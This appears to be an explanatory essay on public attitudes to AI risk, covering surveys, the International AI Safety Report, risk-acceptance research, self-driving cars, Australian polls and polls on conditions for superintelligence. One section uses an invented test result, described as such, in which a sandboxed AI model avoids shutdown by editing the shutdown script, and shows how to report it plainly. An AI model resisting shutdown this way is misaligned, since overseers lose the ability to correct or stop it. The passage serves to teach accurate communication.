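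Another 97 participants read articles about the severe dangers of AI. Afterward they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make it safe. The data were too weak to tell if their views on whether humans will lose control of AI had changed. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so some of the drop in confidence may come from the questions. They asked about AI's effect on society in the same words both times, and the evidence of a change there was much stronger.

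A live event had similar effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, presented counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys, which asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded.

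The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but newcomers to the subject often did, as the table shows. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
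| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The newcomers' shift is harder to dismiss as chance, though it comes from only nine people. There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people took only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate its effect.

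The audience was also unusually worried about AI. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll. Their typical estimate of the risk was around 50%, whereas the median AI researcher gave 5% on a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are probably more open than most to its argument.

The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, the largest rise of any group. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. It may be, but people also become more confident after hearing a good speaker who is wrong. The survey had no factual questions, so it cannot show whether the newcomers understood the subject better.

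### How the International AI Safety Report words its findings

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, is written for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations, so it is closer to explanation than most writing on AI risk. It often describes what AI can do by how long the work would take a person. For example, at the start of 2026, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. This is much easier to picture than a benchmark score, although the reader can't tell from "reliably" how often the agents fail. The report also describes weaknesses alongside strengths. Systems that answer expert-level science questions may struggle to count the objects in a picture, which someone who knew only about the first ability would probably not expect.

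Some figures are less helpful. The summary reports that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software during a competition, but not how many there were or how many a human expert would have found, so a lay reader cannot tell whether 77% is impressive.

Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress by 2030 could slow down, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically. Their forecast resembles the vague sentence in the trust experiments because it gives no probabilities, but it also includes reasons. For example, data or energy could run short, or AI could begin to speed up AI research. Readers can watch for these developments, which is more useful than being told that a number could be higher or lower.

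The summary describes both sides of a disagreement among economists. Some expect new jobs to make up for the ones AI eliminates, and others expect much lower employment and wages. The summary does not give the number of economists on each side, so readers cannot tell whether they are evenly split or a few dissenters disagree with a large majority.

Careful wording can still confuse people. According to the summary, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they "could not exclude the possibility" that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. One reader may take this as a finding that the models do help, and another as a legal precaution. It would be clearer to write that the tests did not settle whether the models would help.

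### Rewriting a shutdown test for a lay reader

Suppose a developer publishes the following result. The example is invented, but the style is typical.

> We ran 200 sandboxed agentic rollouts on spreadsheet tasks, keeping the prompt and scaffold fixed. We explicitly instructed the model to allow shutdown, but in 6 rollouts (3.0%) it avoided shutdown by editing the shutdown script.

A version for someone outside the field might read:

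> Researchers gave an AI model spreadsheet work to do 200 times, on a computer sealed off from the outside world. They told the model that if the computer began to shut down, it should let that happen. The model did so 194 times. The other 6 times, it changed the shutdown program so that the computer stayed on. The researchers used one wording of the instruction and one set of tools, and the model might behave differently with others. The test does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use, why the model did it, or whether people could have stopped the model in another way, such as by cutting the power.

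The second version is more than three times as long, mostly because it explains what the test does not show. An engineer would know this from the words "sandboxed" and "fixed", but a lay reader would not. It gives both 194 and 6 because readers might draw a conclusion from either number alone. It also replaces "circumvented termination" with a description of what the model did. Writing "the AI tried to save itself" would attribute a motive to the model that the researchers did not test for.

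A campaigner and a developer could both use the same test result to persuade. The campaigner might write that an AI sabotaged its own off switch, and the developer that its model accepts shutdown 97% of the time. Each statement fits the data but omits the test setting and half of the result. The developer's statement also makes 97% sound like a fixed property of the model, when another 200 runs could have produced a few more or fewer failures.

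The writer of the lay version could check it by asking a few readers how many times the model kept the computer on, where the test took place, and how often the same model would resist shutdown in an ordinary office. The test does not answer the last question, so if many readers say 3%, the writer should rewrite that part. Readers who understand the result may still disagree about whether to fund the model, because only some will find 6 failures in 200 alarming.

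## How much risk people say they will accept from AI

Whether 6 failures in 200 is alarming depends on what a failure could lead to and how much risk people will accept. People drive, fly and take medicines because they want the benefits, even though each of these kills some people every year. A risk is tolerable if people will live with it for the sake of a benefit, provided someone keeps it under review and reduces it where practicable. Researchers have tried to measure how much risk people will tolerate by studying the hazards they already accept (revealed preference) or by asking them directly (expressed preference).

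### Inferring acceptance from accident records

The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt at the first method in 1969. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, explain that he relied on two assumptions: that national accident records show how much risk people accept from a technology, and that these preferences last long enough to guide later decisions. He then compared deaths with benefits for activities such as driving, flying and using electric power. The results suggested that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. They also suggested that the acceptable risk *R* rises with about the third power of the benefit *B*:

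*R* ∝ *B*³

By this rule, people would tolerate eight times the risk from a technology that gave them twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen repeated the calculations with Starr's own data and got different rules. For voluntary activities, the best fit had risk rising as the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify about 3.5 times the risk. For involuntary activities, Starr had only four data points, and he had placed the one for natural hazards arbitrarily because natural hazards have no benefit. The other three gave roughly a sixth power, so doubling the benefit would justify 64 times the risk. Even those three were uncertain, since Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person and another reasonable method gave about $100. The two fitted curves also cross, so the ratio of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks holds only for some levels of benefit.

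Accident records also show the risks people put up with, which may not be the risks they would choose. Starr noted that more people took to driving as it became safer, and treated the level at which the risk settled as society's judgment of what was acceptable. Otway and Cohen point out that real disposable incomes roughly quadrupled over the same period, so more people may have driven simply because they could afford cars. Starr attached caveats to his numbers, but other writers often quoted the numbers without them.

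Revealed preference provides very little evidence of how much risk people will accept from advanced AI. Nobody has a record of past losses of control, and most of the people at risk have not chosen that risk. Someone who uses a chatbot accepts that it may give her a wrong answer, but her use is no evidence that she accepts the risk from a much more capable system, which she would face even if she stopped using AI.

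### Asking how safe is safe enough

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues tried asking people instead. They surveyed members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited in 2013 through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs.

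Some participants rated how likely each activity was to kill people, and the others rated its benefits to society. The lowest item on each list scored 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky or beneficial scored 20. Everyone then judged whether each activity's risk was acceptable. If an activity was safer than necessary, they wrote down how many times riskier it could become. If it was too risky, they wrote down how many times safer it would have to be, and dividing the perceived risk by that number gives the acceptable risk. Cars, for example, had a perceived risk of 50. Participants who had rated risks wanted cars 7.9 times safer, which gives an acceptable risk of 6.3. Those who had rated benefits wanted them 4.7 times safer.

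Some other answers are odd. Participants thought skiing should be 7 to 12 times safer but mountain climbing, which they rated as more dangerous, only 2 to 4 times safer. The two groups had only 33 and 42 people, so a few extreme answers could have caused this. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of all 30 items, but on average they thought that level of risk was about right. This may reflect opinions about gun control more than a general standard of safety.

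Neither method gives a stable measure of how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. In 1978 people accepted somewhat more risk from activities they thought more beneficial, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fox-Glassman and Weber later found no such link. The share of judgments that an activity should be safer also fell from half to about a quarter between the two studies. Many of the activities had become less deadly by then, and the people in the two studies were very different, so the comparison cannot show that Americans now tolerate more risk.

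### Dread and unfamiliarity

Statisticians often measure a risk by its expected deaths, the number of people who would die multiplied by the probability that they will. Slovic and his colleagues found that other features of a hazard strongly affect how risky it seems, and that some of these features tend to occur together. They called one such combination dread risk. A dreaded hazard can kill many people at once, is usually fatal, and leaves those exposed with little control. Another combination, unknown risk, describes hazards that are new, slow to show their effects, or poorly understood by scientists and the people exposed to them.

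The table gives some of Fox-Glassman and Weber's results. The last three columns rate each hazard from 1 to 7 on how much people can avoid it by skill or care, how much it tends to kill many at once, and how much people dread it, with higher numbers meaning more. A factor below 1 means that participants would have accepted more risk than there was.

| Hazard | Perceived risk | Times safer it should be | Personal control | Kills many at once | Dread |
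|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5–2.7 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.7–7.9 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7–0.8 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 1.6–1.9 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Participants rated nuclear power as riskier than cars, though cars kill far more people. But dread did not determine how much risk they would accept. They gave flying the same score as nuclear power for its potential to kill many people at once, and a high score for dread, yet they would have accepted it being slightly more dangerous. Perhaps a long safety record can make a dreaded hazard acceptable.

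AI was not one of the 30 hazards, so its place on these scales has to be inferred from other surveys. Advanced AI probably belongs near nuclear power on dread. In the American survey that included the knowledge quiz, at least half of every group thought the prospect of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 Australians, in which 25% thought AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Advanced AI would also rank high on unfamiliarity. The people who rated the 30 hazards thought scientists understood the risks of nuclear power well, whereas AI experts disagree about whether loss of control is even plausible.

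Everyday AI probably ranks much lower on both. People choose to use chatbots, and millions do so daily without obvious harm. Opinions also vary with the task. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, surveyed 488 Germans about using AI to give legal advice or settle disputes. They cite an earlier German study of 71 uses of AI, in which people saw having AI decide legal cases as risky and of little benefit to society. They also argue that a general risk rating does not show what people fear, which in a court might be a wrongful conviction, bias, or a judge without empathy. A survey that asks only about "AI" may therefore combine one person's opinion of a recipe assistant with another's of a system that could escape human control.

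Some of the worry about AI may come from the person rather than the technology. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) divides 5,255 US adults into four groups by their answers to nine Pew questions about AI risk. The groups that worried more about AI also considered ordinary driving hazards more serious. This fits a theory that people's broader view of the world shapes how they see risks of every kind. If so, better evidence about AI would change some of these people's views less than one might expect.

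Experts sometimes treat dread as an error. *Risk within Reason*, an article about how society manages danger, argues that people often give too much weight to improbable but vivid risks and to hard-to-estimate risks from new technologies, while neglecting familiar ones such as driving and diet. This argument is good when there are reliable death counts to compare. It is weaker for advanced AI, because nobody has measured the risk and so nobody can show that people overestimate it. Expected deaths also leave out some things that matter. A hundred deaths in one village may destroy a community, which the same number spread across a country would not. People may reasonably care about this difference, and about whether the victims had agreed to the risk.

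### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest to a measured case, because people have said how safe they want them to be and there is now a safety record to compare with their answers. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China, randomly assigning half to answer questions about human-driven cars and half to answer the same questions about self-driving cars. Each question gave a death rate, such as one death per a given number of kilometers driven or per a given number of people. Respondents chose whether they would never accept that rate, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept, or fully accept it.

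Respondents were not asked to compare self-driving and human-driven cars directly, so they could not simply declare that machines should do better, but they still held self-driving cars to a stricter standard. *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), the press release about the study, reports that they wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which would mean preventing 75% to 80% of current road deaths. Liu and colleagues took this as the level of safety people would tolerate, and proposed a hundredfold improvement as the level people would broadly accept.

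The study also shows that people's answers can differ greatly from their behavior. Traffic kills about 17.4 people per 100,000 worldwide each year. Half of the respondents would accept self-driving cars only if they killed at most one person per two million each year, a rate about 350 times lower. If respondents were four to five times more lenient with human drivers on this scale too, they would have wanted ordinary driving to be 70 to 90 times safer than it is. Yet most people travel by road. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants, who were thinking of human drivers, also wanted cars to be about five to eight times safer. Some of the apparent demand for safer machines may therefore be dissatisfaction with road deaths in general. The Tianjin study used a convenience sample, so its results may not represent even that city.

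Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, appears to have passed the threshold of being four to five times as safe as human drivers in injury crashes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, which means the human drivers had about 5.6 times as many.

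But people in Tianjin were judging the risk of death, and fatal crashes are much rarer than crashes that injure people. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary drivers would be involved in about three deaths over the distance Waymo analyzed. That is too few to tell whether a car is five times as safe or only twice as safe.

The public has partly accepted driverless cars. Fortune reports that Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so many people are willing to take the risk as passengers. Ridership does not show whether pedestrians accept the risk, because they have not chosen it. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways despite the company's injury record, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody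 was hurt.

People's trust in AI may affect their views of self-driving cars more than the cars' driving record does. In the Pew data, people's views on whether AI drives better or worse than humans depended more on their trust in AI than on how much they worried about it. A single survey cannot show whether these views have changed as the cars have driven more miles.

### What Australians said they would accept

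The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) asked about AI's most serious risks. Researchers at the University of Queensland questioned 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three main results:

- 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. A majority supported even a 50-year delay.
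- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

Noetel, a psychologist at the university, uses the results to argue for mandatory safety tests and independent audits. His article does not quote the questions or explain how the researchers found their respondents. It refers readers to a technical report, which UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates to November 26, 2025. The survey's 2024 round used an online panel with quotas for age, gender and state. If the 2025 round did the same, its results could be off by more than the usual margin of about 3 points, and "half" could mean a small majority or a small minority.

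The aviation result is probably the least informative, even though it is the largest. Few people would ask for AI to be more dangerous than flying if safety cost nothing. Fox-Glassman and Weber reminded their participants, who thought aviation itself could be a little riskier, that safety improvements "come at a price". "AI systems" is also a broad term. A respondent might have imagined a medical chatbot or a driverless taxi, for which a death rate like an airline's makes sense, or a future system that could cause a global disaster.

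The other two questions are better because they make people choose between safety and something else they might want, which is time in one question and large benefits in the other. It would still help to know how the questions described a catastrophe, since weighing a ten-year wait against a million deaths is very different from weighing it against the death of everybody.

### Where the figure of 4,000 comes from

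Noetel writes that experts' assessments make AI at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, and that AI experts put it at 30,000 times. He puts the risk of dying at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year. Multiplying those deaths by 4,000 gives 600,000 a year, which roughly matches his comparison with five Dreamliners crashing every day, at around 330 people per plane.

The article does not show the calculation, but the general form must be something like this:

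ratio = (*p* × *D* ÷ *T*) ÷ 150

Here *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *D* is the number of people it would kill, and *T* is the number of years the forecast covers. Noetel mentions forecasts of a 2% to 12% risk of catastrophe by 2100, about 75 years away. The 2% figure gives 600,000 deaths a year only if the catastrophe would kill 2.25 billion people, a number he does not mention.

A forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 may explain it. It included superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and specialists in AI. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. The median AI specialist gave 12% and 3%. With a world population of 8 billion,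 and counting each catastrophe short of extinction as killing exactly a tenth of it, the superforecasters' answers work out as follows:

- Extinction: 0.38% of 8 billion is about 30 million expected deaths.
- Other catastrophes: 1.75% of 800 million is 14 million expected deaths.
- Together: about 44 million, or 590,000 a year over 75 years.

That is about 3,900 times the number of deaths from flying. The same method gives about 28,000 times for the AI specialists. Both results are so close to Noetel's that he probably did something similar. If so, the 12% came from people chosen for their knowledge of AI, not from the people he describes as having "proven track records" in prediction.

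The ratio changes enormously with the inputs, as the table shows. All the rows cover 75 years.

| Assumption | Average deaths a year | Ratio to flying |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists' answers in the tournament | 4.2 million | 28,000 |
| 2% chance that everyone dies | 2.1 million | 14,000 |
| Superforecasters' answers in the tournament | 590,000 | 3,900 |
| 2% chance that a tenth of humanity dies | 210,000 | 1,400 |
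| 0.1% chance that a tenth of humanity dies | 11,000 | 70 |
| 2% chance that a million people die | 270 | 2 |

The superforecasters' ratio depends mostly on the small chance of extinction, which accounts for two-thirds of the expected deaths. Their forecast of 0.38% cannot be checked against experience, and there would be just as little evidence against a forecast of 0.038%. The ratio also depends on the period chosen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-year horizon instead. If most of the danger comes from systems that do not exist yet, the average risk over the next five years will be much lower than the average over the century.

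Flying is also an unusually safe activity to compare with AI. The forecast average of 590,000 deaths a year is about 7 per 100,000 people. That would make AI 4,000 times as dangerous as flying but less than half as dangerous as the world's road traffic.

Both comparisons are averages over a forecast period, not counts of people AI is killing now. A dam with a 2% chance of bursting in the next 75 years and drowning all 10,000 people in the valley below would kill, on average, between two and three people a year. But it would probably kill nobody, and if it did burst, everyone would die on the same day. An insurer could use the average, but the residents would want to know whether anyone was inspecting the dam. Noetel writes that the equivalent of five plane crashes a day is the level of risk that Australians "currently face", which makes a forecast for the rest of the century sound like a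 count of today's deaths.

Most of these objections don't undermine his broader point. Even a reader who rejects the figure of 4,000 can conclude that AI falls far short of aviation's standard. To match aviation's 150 deaths a year, the chance over 75 years of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would have to be about 1 in 70,000. None of the groups of forecasters he mentions puts the risk anywhere near that low.

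### Whether the answers fit together

Eighty percent of respondents supported a delay that would leave the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.5%. That risk would be about 360 times higher than the risk from flying if the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, and about 3,600 times higher if it killed everyone. Respondents who held AI to the standard of aviation should therefore have found it intolerable.

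The two answers do not necessarily conflict, because a person can support a delay that lowers the risk and still think the remaining risk is too high. The delay question measures how long people would wait for a large reduction in risk, not whether they would accept the 0.5% that remains.

The 1% question is harder to reconcile with the one about aviation. If half of the respondents refused the risk, the other half accepted it or were undecided. Since 94% wanted AI to be as safe as flying, at least 44% must have wanted that without rejecting a 1% chance of catastrophe, assuming that everyone answered both questions. Many of them may have had everyday products in mind when they answered the aviation question. Others may have changed their minds because the 1% question offered them so much, as Starr's theory predicts, though his curve would have to be much steeper to explain a change this large.

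People who refused were turning down a deal that looks very good for them personally. Someone who expects to live another 40 years would lose about five months of life on average from a 1% risk of death, and would gain 20 years. They may have understood this arithmetic and still refused because they doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, were thinking of their children, or felt that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone else's life.

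The delay would also lead to deaths if advanced AI would have saved lives in that time. Suppose again that a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. Reducing its probability from 5% to 0.5% would save 36 million lives on average. A ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than that if AI would otherwise have prevented over 3.6 million deaths a year, about 6% of the total. Cancer kills more people than this each year, so someone who expects AI to cure it soon could reasonably oppose the delay. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, AI would have to prevent more than half of all deaths for the delay to cause more deaths than it prevented.

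If the delay were 50 years and the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the break-even point would fall to 720,000 lives a year. Support remained above half even though the delay was five times as long. Perhaps most Australians expect few benefits from advanced AI, or would rather do without it. They may also have agreed to "a delay" without thinking much about its length.

### Small probabilities

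Most people have little experience with probabilities as small as these. In daily life, people take both 1% and 0.1% to mean that something probably won't happen, although one is ten times the other. Nobody can learn the difference from repeated catastrophes the way a commuter learns how often the train is late.

The percentages people give when asked about AI risk can be unreliable, as an American survey shows. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average was 26%, but the median was 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. In a survey two months earlier, where people chose a description instead of a number, about 66% had rated extinction as "not at all likely". The questions differed, but it is hard to believe that opinion moved from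 there to a median of 15% in two months. Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may not understand what different probabilities imply.

People's level of worry did not match their risk estimates either. In the June survey, about 68% of respondents said they worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Someone who believed there was a 15% chance that AI would kill everyone would probably worry more. But the question was about daily life, and people often put distant dangers out of their minds.

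These problems weaken some of the Australian answers more than others. A figure such as 0.5% cannot serve as a safety limit, because respondents would probably have given much the same answers for 0.3% or 0.8%. Their preference for safety over speed is more credible, since it does not depend on reading a small decimal correctly. Australians are also more cautious than enthusiastic in other polls. When Roy Morgan made people choose, 65% said AI creates more problems than it solves. Safe AI Campaign, a group that campaigns for regulation, worded its question differently in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), and 46% said the risks outweigh the benefits.

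A pollster could test how much the size of the risk matters by randomly assigning people to groups and offering each group the same benefits at a different risk. One group might consider a 1% chance of catastrophe, another 0.1%, and a third 1 in 100,000, shown with a picture of 100,000 dots. If far fewer people refused at the lowest risk, their answers could help regulators set a limit. If half of each group refused, they would be objecting to taking any such risk, and a developer could not persuade them by lowering it.

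## What conditions people set for building advanced AI

Many people can say what they want a company to do before it builds a more powerful AI system, even though few can say whether a 0.5% risk of catastrophe is too high. They might want proof that people can control the system, a test by someone outside the company, or a way to switch it off. Pollsters have asked about all of these conditions, mostly in the United States. Support for similar conditions can differ by tens of percentage points between questions.

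### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known conditions come from a campaign letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people had signed it by July 2026, including 5,000 through the campaign group Ekō.

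Many of the Statement's signatories agree on little else. As Hardin reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), they include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They also seem to want different things from it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue superintelligence at all, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls it "completely unnecessary". Good evidence of control might satisfy Russell, but it would not address Fry's or Moore's objections.

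Loose wording probably made it easier for such different people to sign. The Statement does not specify which scientists would have to agree, or how many. Employees of AI companies know the systems best but have a stake in the answer. Agreeing that superintelligence "will be" built safely is also different from agreeing that it can be. Scientists might believe that a careful developer could do it but doubt that companies racing each other would.

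The Statement leaves public buy-in equally undefined. It does not specify which countries or what share of the population must agree, or whether people would express their consent through a poll, a referendum or their elected representatives. If a poll were enough, whoever wrote the question would have great influence over the result.

### Objections and replies

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects the arguments over the Statement, which he signed. The main critic he quotes, the AI policy writer Dean Ball, objects that a prohibition would work only if countries enforced it together, and that the enforcing body would need dangerous amounts of power. Without such a body, Ball argues, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI at the time, agreed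 with Ball and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied by asking why the enforcement Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. He also argued that people can declare a shared goal before they have a plan, and that declaring it helps by showing everyone how many others agree. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, similarly argued that people were right to want child labor banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that a ban on child labor is far easier to enforce.

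Ball objected more specifically to the condition itself. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had opposed superintelligence forever, but he could not see how existing research could continue in practice under a rule of "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, though the Statement does not mention such a level.

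Mowshowitz also argues that the prohibition covers only systems that might plausibly be superintelligent, so critics who think superintelligence is far off should expect it to change little for years. This is a fair reply to Krishnan, who said he did not expect such systems soon. The argument gets weaker as AI improves, because the prohibition would then stop more of the research that companies are doing.

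One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the two conditions. Cars and televisions went on sale without a scientific consensus or a public vote. Medicines are a partial exception because regulators require evidence before a company can sell them, but nobody polls the public about each new drug. Public buy-in is therefore the more unusual condition. Its supporters can answer that advanced AI, unlike a new television, could put people at risk who never chose to use it.

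### How many people would wait

The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's survey alongside the Statement. It found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until developers had shown it was safe and controllable, or should never exist. Thirty percent of all adults chose "never", which leaves 34% who would wait. Hardin's announcement describes the whole 64% as wanting to wait for scientific agreement, but only the 34% set a condition that developers could meet with evidence.

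Fewer people chose "never" for expert-level AI, which would match skilled people rather than far exceed them. The Future of Life Institute reports that 17% did so and another 40% would wait for proof. Only 5% wanted either technology "as quickly as possible". For superhuman AI, 16% accepted development either at full speed or through normal business processes, so about one in ten Americans would let companies go ahead without wanting them to hurry. Tegmark's statement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" includes this group in the 95%.

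The Future of Life Institute later tested wording close to the Statement's in an online poll of 1,004 likely voters in February 2026, reported in *AI Principles* (2026). When asked whether superintelligence "should be prohibited" until there was scientific consensus and strong public support, 45% strongly agreed, 24% somewhat agreed and 9% disagreed. The remaining 24% were not sure, compared with 14% on whether powerful AI must have a way for its operators to shut it down. None of the earlier questions had explained what superintelligence was, so some of these people may have been unsure what the word meant rather than whether they supported the policy.

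In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters several versions of the question (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. The institute also asked about a ban on any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred a set of required safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

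In late September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% said they should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

The table puts these results in order. Support for waiting includes people who would never allow the technology.

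| Date | What must happen first | Possible answers | Support for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Companies show they can control AI smarter than humans | Agree or disagree | 82% |
| February 2026 | Scientific consensus and public support for superintelligence | Five levels of agreement | 69% |
| Autumn 2025 | Proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable | A range from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 64% |
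| June 2026 | Proof that systems beyond today's are safe | A ban or no regulation | 63% |
| September 2026 | Someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI | Stop, slow down, or two other choices | 30% |
| June 2026 | Proof that systems beyond today's are safe | A ban or required safeguards | 21% |

People are much less likely to choose a halt if they can choose a milder restriction instead. The June poll shows this best, because the same voters considered almost identical descriptions of the ban, and only the alternative changed. At least 42% of them preferred the ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to safeguards, so for these people a ban seems to be a second choice.

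People's answers also depend on the type of AI they are asked about. The autumn 2025 survey offered several options that would let development continue, yet almost two-thirds of people wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which could include the next version of a chatbot, and a person can consistently want to stop superhuman AI but only slow down the next chatbot.

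This may explain an apparent contradiction in the June poll. At least 48% of voters both agreed that AI smarter than humans should wait until companies can control it and chose safeguards over a ban. Perhaps they did not expect the next few systems to be smarter than humans. The safeguards also included measures to stop AI from "evading human control", so voters could reasonably have thought this option met their condition. The question did not cover what would happen if a company tried to build such measures and failed, which is when the two policies differ most.

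### Tests and safety standards

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the June poll, compares eight questions about government oversight. A majority supported oversight on all eight, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. The institute presents this as evidence that a majority supports oversight however the question is framed. But each question described a different policy, so the differences in support reflect opinions of the policies as well as the wording.

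The 78% comes from the choice between required safeguards and no regulation. According to the report, most of its forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection, but the published wording of this one did not. It mentioned that safeguards would help prevent bioweapons and loss of control, but not that they might cost money or slow anything down. Three other questions each described a single proposal with arguments from both sides, and support ranged from 59% to 71%. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how people would feel after a public debate.

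Support also seems to depend on who does the testing. Seventy-one percent backed a bill that would make companies test their most powerful systems before release, while 59% backed letting government experts test them. Republicans supported government testing more than Democrats did (65% to 56%), although they are usually warier of regulation. They may have trusted the government more because Donald Trump was president.

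Most voters want testing to be compulsory. In June, 65% preferred a required government review and 22% a voluntary one. In a Quinnipiac poll completed on September 27, respondents supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", by 86% to 9%. Two days later, Trump announced that AI companies would police themselves, with voluntary measures that include outside safety assessments, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

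The Quinnipiac result is one of the most useful in these polls because respondents supported the standards after reading about a downside, and Quinnipiac does not campaign on AI. Support could still fall if people had to consider what the standards contained. "Independent" might mean a government agency, a university or a firm that the developer pays, and people trust these to very different degrees.

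### Off switches

The condition with the broadest support is an off switch. In June, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed one, and 6% disagreed. In the February poll, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly.

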